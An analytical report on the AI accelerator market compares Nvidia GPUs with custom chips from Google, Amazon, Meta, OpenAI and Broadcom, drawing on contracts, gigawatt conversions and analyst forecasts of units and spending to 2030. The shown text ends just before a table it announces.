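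How much each Nvidia generation improves inference is less certain. In *Which accelerator ranks highest for token cost efficiency on independent inference benchmarks* (2026), NVIDIA claims a 35-fold fall in cost per token from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell Ultra. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models the generations up to the H100 and finds a speed gain of only about 25% per generation at a fixed cost. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because one measures cost and the other speed. But NVIDIA's figure comes from one favourable model, so a buyer deciding whether to wait for a custom chip should treat the 35-fold fall as a best case.

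Supply gives Nvidia another advantage. According to Patel and colleagues, cloud companies in which Nvidia has invested avoid rival chips, and others have to choose between hosting TPUs and getting allocations of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Companies that develop custom chips must also arrange their own manufacturing. Google's planned TPU v8e depends on a new Intel packaging method that was still being qualified in April 2026. Counterpoint Research does not expect mass production before late 2027 and warns that packaging yields could reduce the number delivered.

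Several alternatives to Nvidia have already failed or disappointed:

- Meta used TPUs from 2020 to 2023, but only a couple of research teams relied on them heavily. PyTorch, the software Meta's engineers preferred, worked poorly on the chips, and Meta cancelled the contracts in 2023.
- Amazon ended its Inferentia line in favour of Trainium, as Introl's *AI Accelerators Beyond GPUs* reports, because inference had come to need much the same hardware as training.
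- Microsoft's chip programme was still struggling in November 2025, in the view of Patel and colleagues, which left the company renting out other firms' chips at lower returns.
- Intel's Gaudi, a merchant ASIC, missed a sales target of just $500 million in 2024, and Intel wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related stock the following year.

Amazon merged two product lines and kept building chips, and Meta has since shown renewed interest in TPUs. These cases are better evidence that individual projects fail than that custom chips fail as a group.

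### Why the largest buyers can overcome these disadvantages

Most of Nvidia's advantages are worth more to a small customer than to a frontier developer. Adapting the first model to the TPU v7's new software took hundreds of engineering hours, a trivial expense for a company that saves thousands of dollars on each of several hundred thousand chips. Anthropic employs former Google compiler engineers who can write the specialised code. Google, which trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, designs both the model and the chip, so it can choose dimensions that fill the chip's grid. Google is building TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device. It planned to release TorchTPU publicly in October 2026, but engineers will still have to tune the most demanding operations by hand.

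The case for custom chips grows stronger as demand shifts towards inference, because an operator serves the same few models billions of times and can spread the cost of tuning over all of that work. Patel and Singh conclude that ASICs are the better choice at scale for stable, high-volume workloads, while GPUs remain the main chips for training. Google has accordingly split its eighth TPU generation into two chips. The TPU 8i, for inference, adds native 4-bit arithmetic, triples the on-chip memory, and cuts the longest path between chips in a group of about a thousand from 16 steps to 7. These changes address the areas where Nvidia beat the TPU v7.

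Nvidia's racks are strong in the memory and chip-to-chip links that inference depends on, so custom chips don't automatically have an advantage there. In tests so far, the TPU v7's lead is moderate and disappears in some settings. These results give little support to a projection, cited by Spheron, that Nvidia's share of inference will fall from 90% to between 20% and 30% by 2028.

Custom chips can also save a buyer money on Nvidia's, because a credible alternative helps in negotiations even if the buyer never uses it widely. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had cut the cost of its Nvidia fleet by about 30% by late 2025 without using any TPUs, because Nvidia responded to the threat of competition by investing in OpenAI instead of lowering its prices. Nvidia might have invested for other reasons, so the threat may explain only part of the saving.

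The same bargaining could slow the growth of custom chips. If Nvidia halved the GB200's price to about $19,000, the saving on each TPU v7 in the earlier example would fall from $22,500 to about $5,000. Nvidia would still be charging nearly three times the B200's production cost. At that price, a buyer would save nothing by using TPUs if the share of peak performance they achieved was less than 70% of the share Nvidia's chips achieved. But Nvidia currently plans to raise its prices.

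## Contracts and roadmaps that reach towards 2030

Buyers now reserve accelerators a year or more ahead because memory, factory capacity and electricity are scarce. Their contracts give some idea of how the split between custom chips and Nvidia GPUs will change in 2027 and 2028. The table lists the main commitments to custom chips, followed by those that some of the same buyers have made to Nvidia GPUs. GW stands for gigawatt.

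| Date | Parties and chips | Size | Period | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Google and Broadcom, TPUs | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Several years; rack components up to 2031 | Long-term agreement with a dollar commitment; TPU 8i shipping |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Google and Broadcom, TPUs | 3.5 GW, which Broadcom later put at 5 GW | From 2027 | Signed agreement, on top of 1 GW for 2026 |
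| October 2025 | OpenAI and Broadcom, OpenAI's own chips | 10 GW | 2026 to 2029 | 1.3 GW contractual, for 2027; first chips shipped in mid-2026 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI and Amazon, Trainium | About 2 GW | Eight years | Cloud contract |
| April 2026 | Anthropic and Amazon, mainly Trainium | Up to 5 GW | Ten years | Spending commitment; the 5 GW is a ceiling |
| April 2026 | Meta and Broadcom, MTIA | 3 GW by the end of 2028 | To 2029 | First 1 GW ordered |
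| January 2026 | Microsoft, Maia 200 | No stated size | None stated | In service; an internal programme |
| September 2025 | OpenAI and Nvidia | At least 10 GW | From late 2026 | Letter of intent |
| February 2026 | OpenAI and Nvidia, Rubin | 5 GW | None stated | Company announcement |
| November 2025 | Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to 1 GW | None stated | $30 billion cloud commitment; the 1 GW is a ceiling |
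| February 2026 | Meta and Nvidia | Millions of GPUs | Several years | Partnership announcement |

### How the custom agreements have developed

The filing on Google's agreement with Broadcom, as quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, gives a 2031 date only for networking and other rack components. It describes the TPU agreement only as long-term and covering future generations. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* nevertheless describes Broadcom as committed to supplying TPUs through 2031.

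Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in June that Google had committed to a "very substantial" dollar amount, according to the transcript in AllMind's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*. He also expected Google to use other suppliers, and it may already be doing so. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo says Google is cutting its 2027 orders for Broadcom's TPUs in favour of MediaTek's, according to finanzen.at's *Alphabet Just Shared Bad News For Broadcom Investors* (2026). Neither company has confirmed this. A TPU counts as custom whichever company helps design it, so the switch would hurt Broadcom without reducing custom chips' share.

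Anthropic's plans have grown the most. In March 2026, Broadcom expected the company to take about 3 GW of TPUs in 2027, according to Techzine's *Broadcom*. The figure was 3.5 GW in Broadcom's April filing, and in June Tan described the April agreement as covering 5 GW. By September he expected Anthropic to add another 10 GW in 2028, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. With the 1 GW due in 2026, the total is 16 GW in three years. Broadcom also said in its April filing that Anthropic's use of the additional capacity depended on Anthropic's continued commercial success.

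OpenAI's 10 GW plan has barely changed. Morningstar's *Broadcom* describes the plan as running from 2026 to 2029, and Broadcom's latest schedule has 1.3 GW arriving in 2027 and over 5 GW in 2028. That would leave up to 3.7 GW for 2029, minus the small first deliveries in 2026.

Meta's first order is for 1 GW, including networking, with delivery starting in the second half of 2027. Broadcom expected to start production shipments of an MTIA chip in its quarter ending around the start of November 2026, and plans to deliver three generations by the end of 2027.

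Amazon's two agreements are harder to compare with Broadcom's because Amazon is selling computing time, and what it delivers depends on when its data centres open. Microsoft has no outside customer contract for Maia that would show how many of the chips it plans to build.

### The same buyers' commitments to Nvidia

The balance between custom chips and Nvidia's varies widely between buyers. Anthropic favours custom chips by far the most. Its TPU plans through 2028 total 16 GW and its Amazon agreement could add up to 5 GW, while its agreement with Microsoft for Nvidia capacity is capped at 1 GW. Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX, whose data centres mainly use Nvidia GPUs, so it uses more Nvidia chips than the table shows.

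OpenAI is closer to an even split. Its agreements with Broadcom and Amazon add up to 12 GW of custom chips. Its original letter of intent with Nvidia was for at least 10 GW, but a letter of intent doesn't oblige either side to buy or deliver. In February 2026, OpenAI announced half that amount, with 3 GW for inference and 2 GW for training. OpenAI also has an agreement with AMD, and much of the cloud capacity it rents from Microsoft and Oracle runs on Nvidia chips.

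Meta probably still plans more capacity with Nvidia GPUs than with its own chips. Its agreement with Nvidia covers "millions" of GPUs, which means at least two million. Nvidia rates each GPU in a GB200 system at 1.2 kilowatts, so two million would draw 2.4 GW, or about 4.8 GW with the rest of the data centre. Meta plans to have 3 GW of its own chips by the end of 2028. The Nvidia agreement has no published schedule, so some of those GPUs could arrive after that.

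Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy many Nvidia GPUs for their cloud customers, mostly through ordinary purchases that they don't announce in gigawatts. A list of public contracts therefore makes custom chips look more important than they are. Nvidia's sales show the scale better. *Broadcom Aktienanalyse* (2026) reports that Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, about as much as Broadcom expects from AI chips in all of fiscal 2027.

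### Converting a gigawatt into chips and H100e

A power figure can be turned into a number of chips if the power per chip is known:

Chips = contracted power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

H100e = chips × H100e per chip

Overhead is 1 if the contract counts only the power of the chips, and about 2 if it counts the whole data centre, including processors, networking, cooling and electrical losses. Google says that a full TPU v7 system of 9,216 chips draws nearly 10 megawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts per chip. Each chip is worth 2.3 H100e. For the 1 GW of TPU v7s that Anthropic is receiving in 2026, the calculation gives:

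Chips only: 1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.085 kW ≈ 920,000 chips ≈ 2.1 million H100e

Whole site: 1,000,000 kW ÷ 2.17 kW ≈ 460,000 chips ≈ 1.1 million H100e

Google's system figure probably already includes some networking, so an overhead of 2 may be too high. Anthropic's October 2025 agreement with Google also points to the upper end of the range. The companies described it as covering up to a million TPUs and well over a gigawatt, which is somewhat more than 1 kilowatt per chip.

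The same calculation for a GB200, at 1.2 kilowatts and 2.5 H100e per GPU, gives 1.0 to 2.1 million H100e per gigawatt. A gigawatt of TPU v7s and a gigawatt of GB200s provide almost the same computing power, so gigawatts are a fairer way than dollars to compare custom and Nvidia contracts, provided the figures cover the same parts of the data centre. The contracts for 2027 and later mostly involve newer chips, which should deliver more computing power per gigawatt.

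### Orders, commitments and supplier forecasts

Broadcom's figures combine capacity that customers have already ordered with capacity that Tan expects them to order. Purchase orders are the firmest part of these figures. Broadcom booked more than $30 billion of AI chip orders in its quarter to early May 2026 and shipped $10.8 billion. The known orders include Meta's first gigawatt and $6 billion from two customers that Broadcom hasn't named. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported an earlier $10 billion order for TPUs from Anthropic.

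The binding part of an agreement can be much smaller than the total. In June Tan described only 1.3 GW of OpenAI's 10 GW (13%), the portion for 2027, as a contractual commitment. For the 5 GW or more in 2028, he said Broadcom had "line of sight", a phrase he also used for Anthropic's 10 GW and Meta's 3 GW.

Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, called these plans "committed capacity, not aspiration" in Reuters' *Broadcom raises AI chip sales forecast to $115 billion by 2028* (2026). That goes further than Tan's own wording. But Broadcom says it has already secured enough supply for its 2028 forecast, including scarce memory and factory capacity, which would be an expensive mistake if its customers were unlikely to buy.

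The best evidence of one customer's commitments is Anthropic's stock-market filing, which discloses $161 billion in five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*. How many gigawatts the leases pay for depends on what they include. Investors put up $35 billion for Anthropic's first gigawatt. At that price, $161 billion would pay for about 4.6 GW, less than a third of the 16 GW that Broadcom expects to deliver by the end of 2028. But if the leases cover only Broadcom's own chips, they could pay for most of the 16 GW.

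The money for the rest isn't all in place. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone have set up a platform to finance more than 20 GW for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. Its first round was the $35 billion for Anthropic's first gigawatt. The Daily Upside also reports a $63 billion chip sale to Anthropic, financed with debt that the banks plan to sell to bond investors in 2027. Broadcom may guarantee part of the equipment's resale value. It would then share the loss if Anthropic or OpenAI stopped paying and the chips were worth less than expected.

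Broadcom's revenue targets are forecasts, but its recent ones have been accurate or too low. It expects AI chip revenue of $58 billion in fiscal 2026, slightly above its June forecast of $56 billion. It raised its fiscal 2027 target from over $100 billion to about $115 billion and expects $230 billion in fiscal 2028. These totals include networking equipment, some of which goes into GPU clusters. Tan expects networking to settle at around 30% of AI revenue, which would leave about $80 billion for custom accelerators in 2027 and $160 billion in 2028.

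Broadcom's revenue targets don't fit easily with the gigawatts it plans to ship. In June, a TD Cowen analyst pointed out that Tan had previously put Broadcom's revenue at $15–20 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the 10 GW planned for 2027 should bring in $150–200 billion, well above the target. Tan replied only that revenue per gigawatt would rise, which would widen the gap.

In September he offered a partial explanation. According to CRN, he was confident of shipping $350 billion of AI chips in two years but said customers might not have deployed all 30 GW by then. At $15–20 billion per gigawatt, $350 billion would buy only 18 to 23 GW. It would be safer to treat 30 GW as the upper end of what Broadcom's customers will install by late 2028.

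Tan is cautious mostly because of data centres and memory. He said that Broadcom could ship "significantly more", but that he worried whether customers could deploy the chips on time. Broadcom doesn't supply the memory for all the equipment around its chips, and a memory shortage or a late data centre can delay a whole system. Nvidia's customers face the same problems, so such delays would shrink the total fleet more than they would change the share of custom chips in it.

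### Frontier developers' own chips

OpenAI is the first frontier developer outside the hyperscalers to bring its own accelerator into production. OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) announced the chip, Jalapeño, in June. OpenAI designed it to run language models, Broadcom prepared the design for manufacturing, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, works on the boards and racks. At the time, engineering samples were running OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark model in the lab. Broadcom shipped the first chips to OpenAI in its quarter ending 2 August.

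OpenAI and Broadcom say Jalapeño took nine months to develop, with help from OpenAI's own models. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as the usual time from concept to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Faster development would help custom chips in particular, because their designers have to guess what future models will need, but one project is weak evidence that others could match the pace. Jalapeño's successor was approaching tape-out in September, and the companies are already developing a third generation. According to HotHardware, the successor is due in 2028, with a new version every year after that.

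Tan says Jalapeño outperforms Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems at inference and can run models at half the cost of a GPU. These claims come from companies with a stake in the chip's success. Even if they are true, Jalapeño can replace Nvidia GPUs in only part of OpenAI's fleet, because OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia for training. Inference may well be the larger part of that fleet by 2030, though.

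Anthropic runs Claude on chips designed by other companies, and its leases with Broadcom give it more direct control over the hardware than renting cloud capacity would. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to become hyperscalers that run their own data centres. He also argues that AI companies still need a design partner. According to Techzine, he said that designing a chip that works in a laboratory is fairly easy, but producing hundreds of thousands at an acceptable cost is hard. Tan has an interest in making this argument because Broadcom sells that help, but the poor start of Microsoft's Maia chip gives it some support.

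### What the contracts establish for 2028 and for 2030

Custom chip deliveries will almost certainly grow quickly through 2028. Even the low estimate of 18 GW, counted as whole-site power and converted at the TPU v7's efficiency, comes to about 19 million H100e, compared with about 31 million in the entire world in mid-2026. At 30 GW, counted as chip power only, the total would be about 64 million.

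The custom share is much less certain to grow as quickly. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double in each of the next two years, but Nvidia's data centre revenue also more than doubled in the year to July 2026. If both kept doubling, and prices per H100e changed at the same rate, custom chips would not gain on Nvidia. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for its next quarter, 12% more than in the last quarter, which is equivalent to growth of about 59% a year. Custom chips would gain on Nvidia if it grew no faster than that. However, companies often forecast cautiously, and this forecast covers only one quarter.

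The forecasts for custom chips also depend heavily on one company. Anthropic accounts for 15 of the 30 GW that Broadcom expects to supply in 2027 and 2028. If Anthropic took half of its planned capacity and nobody else bought the rest, Broadcom's total would fall by a quarter. OpenAI accounts for another 6.3 GW, and both companies rely on outside investors.

The known contracts contain very little about 2030 itself. OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom ends in 2029. Google's may run longer, but no volume has been published for any year, and Amazon's long contracts don't specify how much capacity will arrive in 2030. Tan said in June that Broadcom could see customers' demand as far as 2028, compared with 2027 three months earlier. If buyers keep ordering about two years ahead, they will place most of their orders for 2030 in 2028.

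Chips delivered by the end of 2028 will also make up a limited part of the 2030 fleet. They would be only 16% of all chips delivered by the end of 2030 if growth continued at the recent rate of 2.5 times a year, or 44% if it slowed to 1.5 times a year. Today's contracts would therefore be much more useful for forecasting the 2030 fleet if the AI boom slowed down, but buyers would also be most likely to cut or delay their orders in a slowdown.

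## Forecasts of how many chips and servers will ship

Public contracts cover only some buyers, so market researchers and investment banks estimate shipments for the whole industry. Most expect ASICs to outnumber GPUs by 2027 or 2028. TrendForce, a research firm in Taiwan, publishes much lower ASIC shares, largely because it counts servers instead of chips and includes cheaper products.

### How forecasters estimate shipments

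Forecasters compare what factories can make with what customers plan to buy. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026), for example, compares foundries' wafer and packaging capacity with data centre spending and the growth of AI applications.

Packaging is especially informative because most leading accelerators go through CoWoS, the TSMC process that mounts the silicon and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package. A forecaster who learns how many CoWoS wafers a designer has reserved can estimate its output:

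Chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × yield

Yield is the fraction of packages that work. For example, 100,000 wafers with 15 packages each and a 90% yield would give 1.35 million chips. If the designer's next chip were larger and only ten packages fitted on each wafer, the same number of wafers would give 900,000. So even when a forecaster gets the wafer order right, the number of chips can be a third lower than forecast.

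Forecasters also run supply-chain checks, in which they ask suppliers about their orders. Counterpoint's checks, for example, indicated that Alchip was joining Amazon's chip programme, which could take business from Marvell. Such checks work less well for TPUs, the largest custom programme. 李 reports in *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU，博通TPU“供应链隐身”不代表订单存疑* that JPMorgan considers the TPU supply chain opaque and gives more weight to Google's agreement with Broadcom and its product and capacity plans.

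The firms sell most of the detail that outsiders would need to check their work. Counterpoint Research's *AI ASICs Shipment Forecast, Dec 2025* (2025) is a client workbook that splits shipments by customer, design partner, wafer source and packaging. TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) estimates how TSMC divides CoWoS capacity among clients, but only subscribers can see the estimate. TrendForce's seven-page *AI ASIC Market Outlook* costs $2,000. DIGITIMES, another Taiwanese research firm, publishes totals for the largest vendors but not the mix of models, which outsiders would need to calculate computing power.

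Forecasters question many of the same suppliers and read each other's work, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. A Taiwanese investment adviser quoted in udn's *Google TPU 明年放量 台廠營收估看增* expects 14.28 million ASICs and 10.686 million GPUs in 2027. DIGITIMES had already published figures that imply almost the same number of GPUs, 10.689 million.

### The main forecasts

The most detailed public forecast for 2027, DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), puts the total at 25.95 million chips, 64.5% more than in 2026. In this forecast, ASIC shipments more than double to 15.26 million, and Nvidia remains the largest vendor with 9.10 million chips, followed by Google with 8.01 million.

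udn's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* reports that DIGITIMES has since cut its Nvidia figure by 500,000, citing new US export rules and large customers' greater use of custom chips. The rules require licences for chips going to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The total is still about 26 million, partly because DIGITIMES now expects more than 3 million chips from Amazon, up from 2.55 million.

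TrendForce's longest-range forecast, *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (March 2026), puts ASIC-based machines at 27.8% of AI servers in 2026 and nearly 40% by 2030. In November, the firm forecast that ASIC chip shipments would double in 2027, according to udn's *集邦：明年AI ASIC出貨動能超越 GPU AI伺服器看增三成*. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026), published the same month, forecasts that TPU servers alone will exceed 40% of the market in 2027.

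The table gives each forecast in the forecaster's own categories, so "ASIC" does not always mean a custom chip.

| Date | Forecaster | What it counts | Forecast | Last year covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Counterpoint Research | ASIC chips for servers | Above 15 million in 2028, passing GPUs | 2028 |
| March 2026 | TrendForce | AI servers | ASICs 27.8% in 2026, nearly 40% in 2030 | 2030 |
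| September 2026 | JPMorgan, reported by 李 | Accelerator chips | ASICs 41% in 2026, 54% in 2027, 55% in 2028 | 2028 |
| October 2026 | DIGITIMES | High-end cloud accelerators | ASICs 15.26 of 25.95 million (59%) | 2027 |
| November 2026 | TrendForce, reported by udn | ASIC chips | Double in 2027, still outgrowing GPUs in 2028 | 2028 |
| November 2026 | DIGITIMES | AI servers | TPU servers above 40% of 4.65 million | 2027 |
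| December 2026 | DIGITIMES, reported by udn | High-end accelerators | ASICs about 60% of 26 million | 2027 |

### Servers against chips

The firms don't all define a server the same way. Analysts cited in udn's *AI 伺服器 2027需求續強 法人估全球出貨量年增24%* count each tray as a server and forecast 5.5 million AI servers for 2027. They expect Nvidia to ship 101,000 racks that year. An NVL72 rack has 18 trays of four GPUs, so those racks could count as 101,000 servers or as 1.8 million.

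Nvidia leads the DIGITIMES forecast of chip shipments for 2027 and Google leads the server forecast, because some Nvidia servers hold eight GPUs, while Google usually mounts four TPUs on a tray. At four per tray, 8.01 million TPUs would fill about 2 million trays, or 43% of the 4.65 million servers.

TrendForce's count also covers a wider range of products. According to udn's *TrendForce：2026年AI server出貨 將年增逾20%*, its AI server research covers both chips with HBM, which it classes as high-end, and chips with graphics memory, which it classes as mid-range or low-end. DIGITIMES defines a high-end AI server as one with HBM. Many of the cheaper servers use ordinary Nvidia GPUs, so including them lowers the ASIC share.

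A rough calculation for 2026 shows the combined effect. TrendForce expects about 2.8 million AI servers, of which 27.8% use ASICs and 69.7% use GPUs, according to TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026). The rest use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can rewire. DIGITIMES's growth rates imply 7.24 million ASICs and 8.54 million GPUs for the same year. Dividing one firm's chips by the other's servers gives:

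ASICs: 7.24 million ÷ 0.78 million servers ≈ 9 per server

GPUs: 8.54 million ÷ 1.95 million servers ≈ 4 per server

The GPU average is low partly because some of TrendForce's GPU servers contain no high-end GPUs. So a 28% share of servers and a 46% share of high-end chips can both be right.

Nvidia's new inference chip, the Groq 3 LPU, could distort chip counts in the opposite direction. TrendForce gives 500 megabytes of memory per chip and 128 gigabytes per full rack, which implies about 256 chips per rack. Counting every LPU as an ASIC would add about 256 units per rack to the ASIC total, even though Nvidia sells them. Counting only chips with HBM avoids this problem because the LPU has none.

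### Which chips DIGITIMES counts as ASICs

DIGITIMES's 59% overstates the custom share because some of its ASICs are merchant chips. The published totals show that Huawei's must be among them:

All GPUs: 25.951 − 15.262 = 10.689 million

GPUs from companies other than Nvidia: 10.689 − 9.096 = 1.593 million

DIGITIMES expects Huawei to ship 2.10 million accelerators, according to udn's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*. That is more than the remaining 1.59 million, which also has to include AMD's GPUs. The analysts who count trays expect up to 15,000 of AMD's new 72-GPU racks in 2027, or 1.08 million chips, which would leave only about 0.5 million for all other chips.

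Huawei's Ascend may be an ASIC as hardware, but commercially it is a merchant chip. Moving it to the merchant side gives:

Custom chips: 15.262 − 2.10 = 13.162 million, or 51% of 25.951 million

Other Chinese suppliers could lower the custom share further. DIGITIMES expects 14.1% of the chips, about 3.66 million, to come from a process at SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. It attributes growth there to Huawei, the merchant designer Cambricon and Chinese cloud companies. Subtracting Huawei's chips leaves 1.56 million. If DIGITIMES counts all of these as ASICs and their designers sell all of them to others, the custom share falls to 45%. The 45% is a lower limit because Chinese cloud companies also design chips for themselves. TrendForce sees the most growth potential among these cloud companies in Alibaba and ByteDance, according to udn's *2027科技產業大預測／全球AI server出貨量年增36% 增幅優於2026年*.

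Differences in how DIGITIMES and JPMorgan treat Huawei may also explain most of the gap between their forecasts. The table shows DIGITIMES's October forecast recalculated in three ways, with the 2026 figures worked back from the forecast's growth rates.

| Forecast | ASIC or custom share, 2026 | ASIC or custom share, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES, own categories | 46% | 59% |
| DIGITIMES, Huawei counted as merchant | 38% | 51% |
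| DIGITIMES, Huawei left out of the total | 41% | 55% |
| JPMorgan | 41% | 54% |

The two forecasts almost match if Huawei is left out. JPMorgan may have excluded Chinese chips from its count, but the match could be a coincidence.

Counterpoint's ASIC count includes few Huawei chips, if any, because TSMC makes close to 99% of the chips in it. Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 40 million ASICs from 2024 to 2028, with annual shipments tripling between 2024 and 2027. Steady growth would put 2027 shipments at roughly 10 million, compared with 13.2 million in the DIGITIMES forecast without Huawei. Counterpoint published its figures almost nine months earlier, before Broadcom's customers expanded their plans, so timing may explain some of the difference.

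### What the forecasts imply for 2030

TrendForce's "nearly 40%" is the only one of these unit forecasts that reaches 2030, and the firm's later work suggests that it may be too low. In March TrendForce expected ASIC servers to gain about 12 percentage points in four years. They had gained seven in one year, from 20.9% in 2025, according to ServerNews' *TrendForce*. In November TrendForce forecast that shipments of ASIC chips would double in 2027 while shipments of all AI servers grew by 30 to 36%. If the number of ASICs per server stayed the same, ASIC servers would already make up 41 to 43% of the market in 2027. The share would be lower if each server held more ASICs.

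Even if the March forecast is right about servers, most high-end chips shipped in 2030 could still be ASICs. At the 2026 ratios of about nine ASICs or four GPUs per server, the 40% of servers that use ASICs would hold just under 60% of the chips. Those ratios combine two firms' estimates and include Huawei, and they are unlikely to last. udn's *TrendForce：預估2027年 Server CPU 出貨年增破40%* reports that TrendForce expects servers to move from one CPU for every eight accelerators towards one for every two, or even one for one. That shift could change what counts as a server.

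DIGITIMES has also published a forecast for 2030, but of packaging revenue. AAP's *Strong Momentum expected for Data Center AI Chip Packaging in 2025-2030* forecasts that GPUs will still bring in over 40% more packaging revenue than application-specific AI chips (ASICs) that year, which would put the ASIC share of the two groups' combined revenue below 42%. ASICs could still make up a majority of units if GPUs have larger and more expensive packages. But the forecast dates from December 2025, before DIGITIMES published its much higher ASIC numbers for 2027.

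In JPMorgan's series, which ends in 2028, the ASIC share of shipments rises from 41% to 54% in 2027, so the ratio of ASICs to GPUs shipped increases by about 70%. In 2028 the share rises only to 55%, so shipments of the two grow at nearly the same rate. If the share then stayed at 55%, custom chips would make up roughly half of the 2030 fleet by number, because the older chips in it include a higher proportion of GPUs.

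This levelling off is hard to reconcile with Broadcom's forecast that its AI chip revenue will double in fiscal 2028. If ASIC shipments also doubled, GPU shipments would have to grow by about 92% to keep the ASIC share at 55%. Broadcom's revenue could double without its shipments doubling if it earned more per chip or sold more networking equipment. TrendForce expects ASICs to keep growing faster than GPUs in 2028, but it is cautious about the whole market that year because of limited electricity, delayed permits and possible spending cuts.

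A slowdown might raise the custom share. TrendForce considers the four largest North American cloud companies the least likely to cut spending, and all four have their own chips. It sees more risk at Oracle and the smaller AI cloud companies, which mostly buy GPUs. But Chinese cloud companies are also at risk, and cuts there would reduce orders for both local merchant chips and custom ones.

Forecasts for a single year ahead have already changed considerably. DIGITIMES lowered its forecast of Nvidia's growth in 2027 from 18.2% to 11.7% within two months. In April, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) trimmed its forecast of the ASIC share for 2026 because delays to Meta's chips had increased demand for GPUs. Such delays can shift sales back to Nvidia within a year, whereas a shortage of electricity holds up both kinds of chip. DIGITIMES reports that North American data centre projects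 already have large backlogs because they lack power, so some servers shipped in 2027 may start running much later.

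## Forecasts of spending on custom and merchant chips

Spending forecasts extend to 2030 more often than unit forecasts do, and they show a much smaller share for custom chips (ASICs). Most analysts who publish a split expect ASICs to account for 20 to 30% of accelerator spending by about 2030. DIGITIMES expects ASICs to make up about 60% of the accelerators shipped in 2027 and Nvidia's GPUs 33.1%, according to udn. The spending and unit forecasts can both be right because an Nvidia GPU costs several times as much as a typical custom chip.

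### The main forecasts

TechInsights' *Narrative* (2025), published in May of that year, gives one of the oldest and clearest splits between GPU and ASIC spending. It put the 2030 market at $457 billion, with $342 billion for GPUs, $104 billion for ASICs and $12 billion for the CPUs in AI servers. ASICs would take 23% of accelerator spending. Eight months later, TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) raised the total to more than $800 billion. It also raised the ASIC forecast, because Google and Amazon had expanded their plans and the memory in ASICs was growing faster than the memory in GPUs, but its public summary doesn't give a new split.

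Futurum Group's *The Age of Agentic Silicon* (2026), the most detailed recent forecast, projects that buyers will spend $604.5 billion on GPUs and $237.2 billion on custom XPUs in 2030, which would give XPUs 28% of the combined total. However, its growth rates imply that XPUs brought in about $37.5 billion in 2025, or 19% of the market, which looks high.

The brokerage Bernstein puts the ASIC share in 2025 at only 10%, according to 鉅亨網's *Bernstein逆勢看多AI！上調伺服器、AI晶片出貨預測、稱2026年是ASIC轉折年* (2026). It expects the share to reach 20% in 2027, while spending on GPUs and ASICs, including their memory, rises from about $190 billion to about $500 billion. (新浪网's *机构：定制AI芯片或将占据更多AI加速器市场份额* (2026), reporting on the same note, gives $50 billion for 2027, evidently a slip by a factor of ten, since Nvidia's data centre business alone took in $89 billion in one quarter of 2026.) If XPUs started from Bernstein's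 10% and grew at Futurum's rates, they would have only about 15.5% of spending in 2030.

The French research firm Yole Group forecasts in *Data Center Semiconductor Trends 2026* (2026) that GPUs will keep about 72% of processor revenue in 2031. That leaves at most 28% for ASICs, and less if the total includes CPUs. The firm's *Computing and AI for Data Centers 2026* (2026) puts all data centre processors at $656 billion in 2031, with ASIC revenue growing 35% a year and GPU revenue 20%.

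ARK, an investment manager, forecasts the highest share for custom chips. Its research director, Frank Downing, wrote in February 2026 that "over a third of the compute market" would be custom silicon by 2030 (quoted in *Cathie Wood Sees Competition For Nvidia As ARK Projects Custom Silicon Boom*, Gairola, 2026). The accompanying chart seems to be the one in *ARK Big Ideas 2026* (Downing and Soja, 2026) that divides server revenue among traditional, GPU and ASIC servers. If so, the third is a share of all server revenue. ForkLog (2026) reports ARK's estimate that GPU and ASIC servers already account for 86% of server computing. At that proportion, a third of all server revenue would be about 39% of revenue from GPU and ASIC servers.

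AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects custom chips (ASICs) to take a smaller share. At a conference held by UBS (2025) in December, an analyst asked whether she still expected ASICs to take 20 to 25% of the market, and she replied that this "feels like the right number". She expected GPUs to remain the significant majority for the next five years or so, because software developers want the freedom to try new algorithms. She did not say whether she meant a share of spending, but AMD states its market sizes in dollars.

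Several forecasts give only a total. In August 2025 the research firm Dell'Oro projected $446 billion for 2029, according to insideHPC's *Study* (2025), and Omdia projected $286 billion for 2030. The most recent is from SemiAnalysis, which cut its 2030 figure to $923 billion in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026).

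The totals in the table are for 2030 unless another year appears. "ASIC" again includes some merchant chips.

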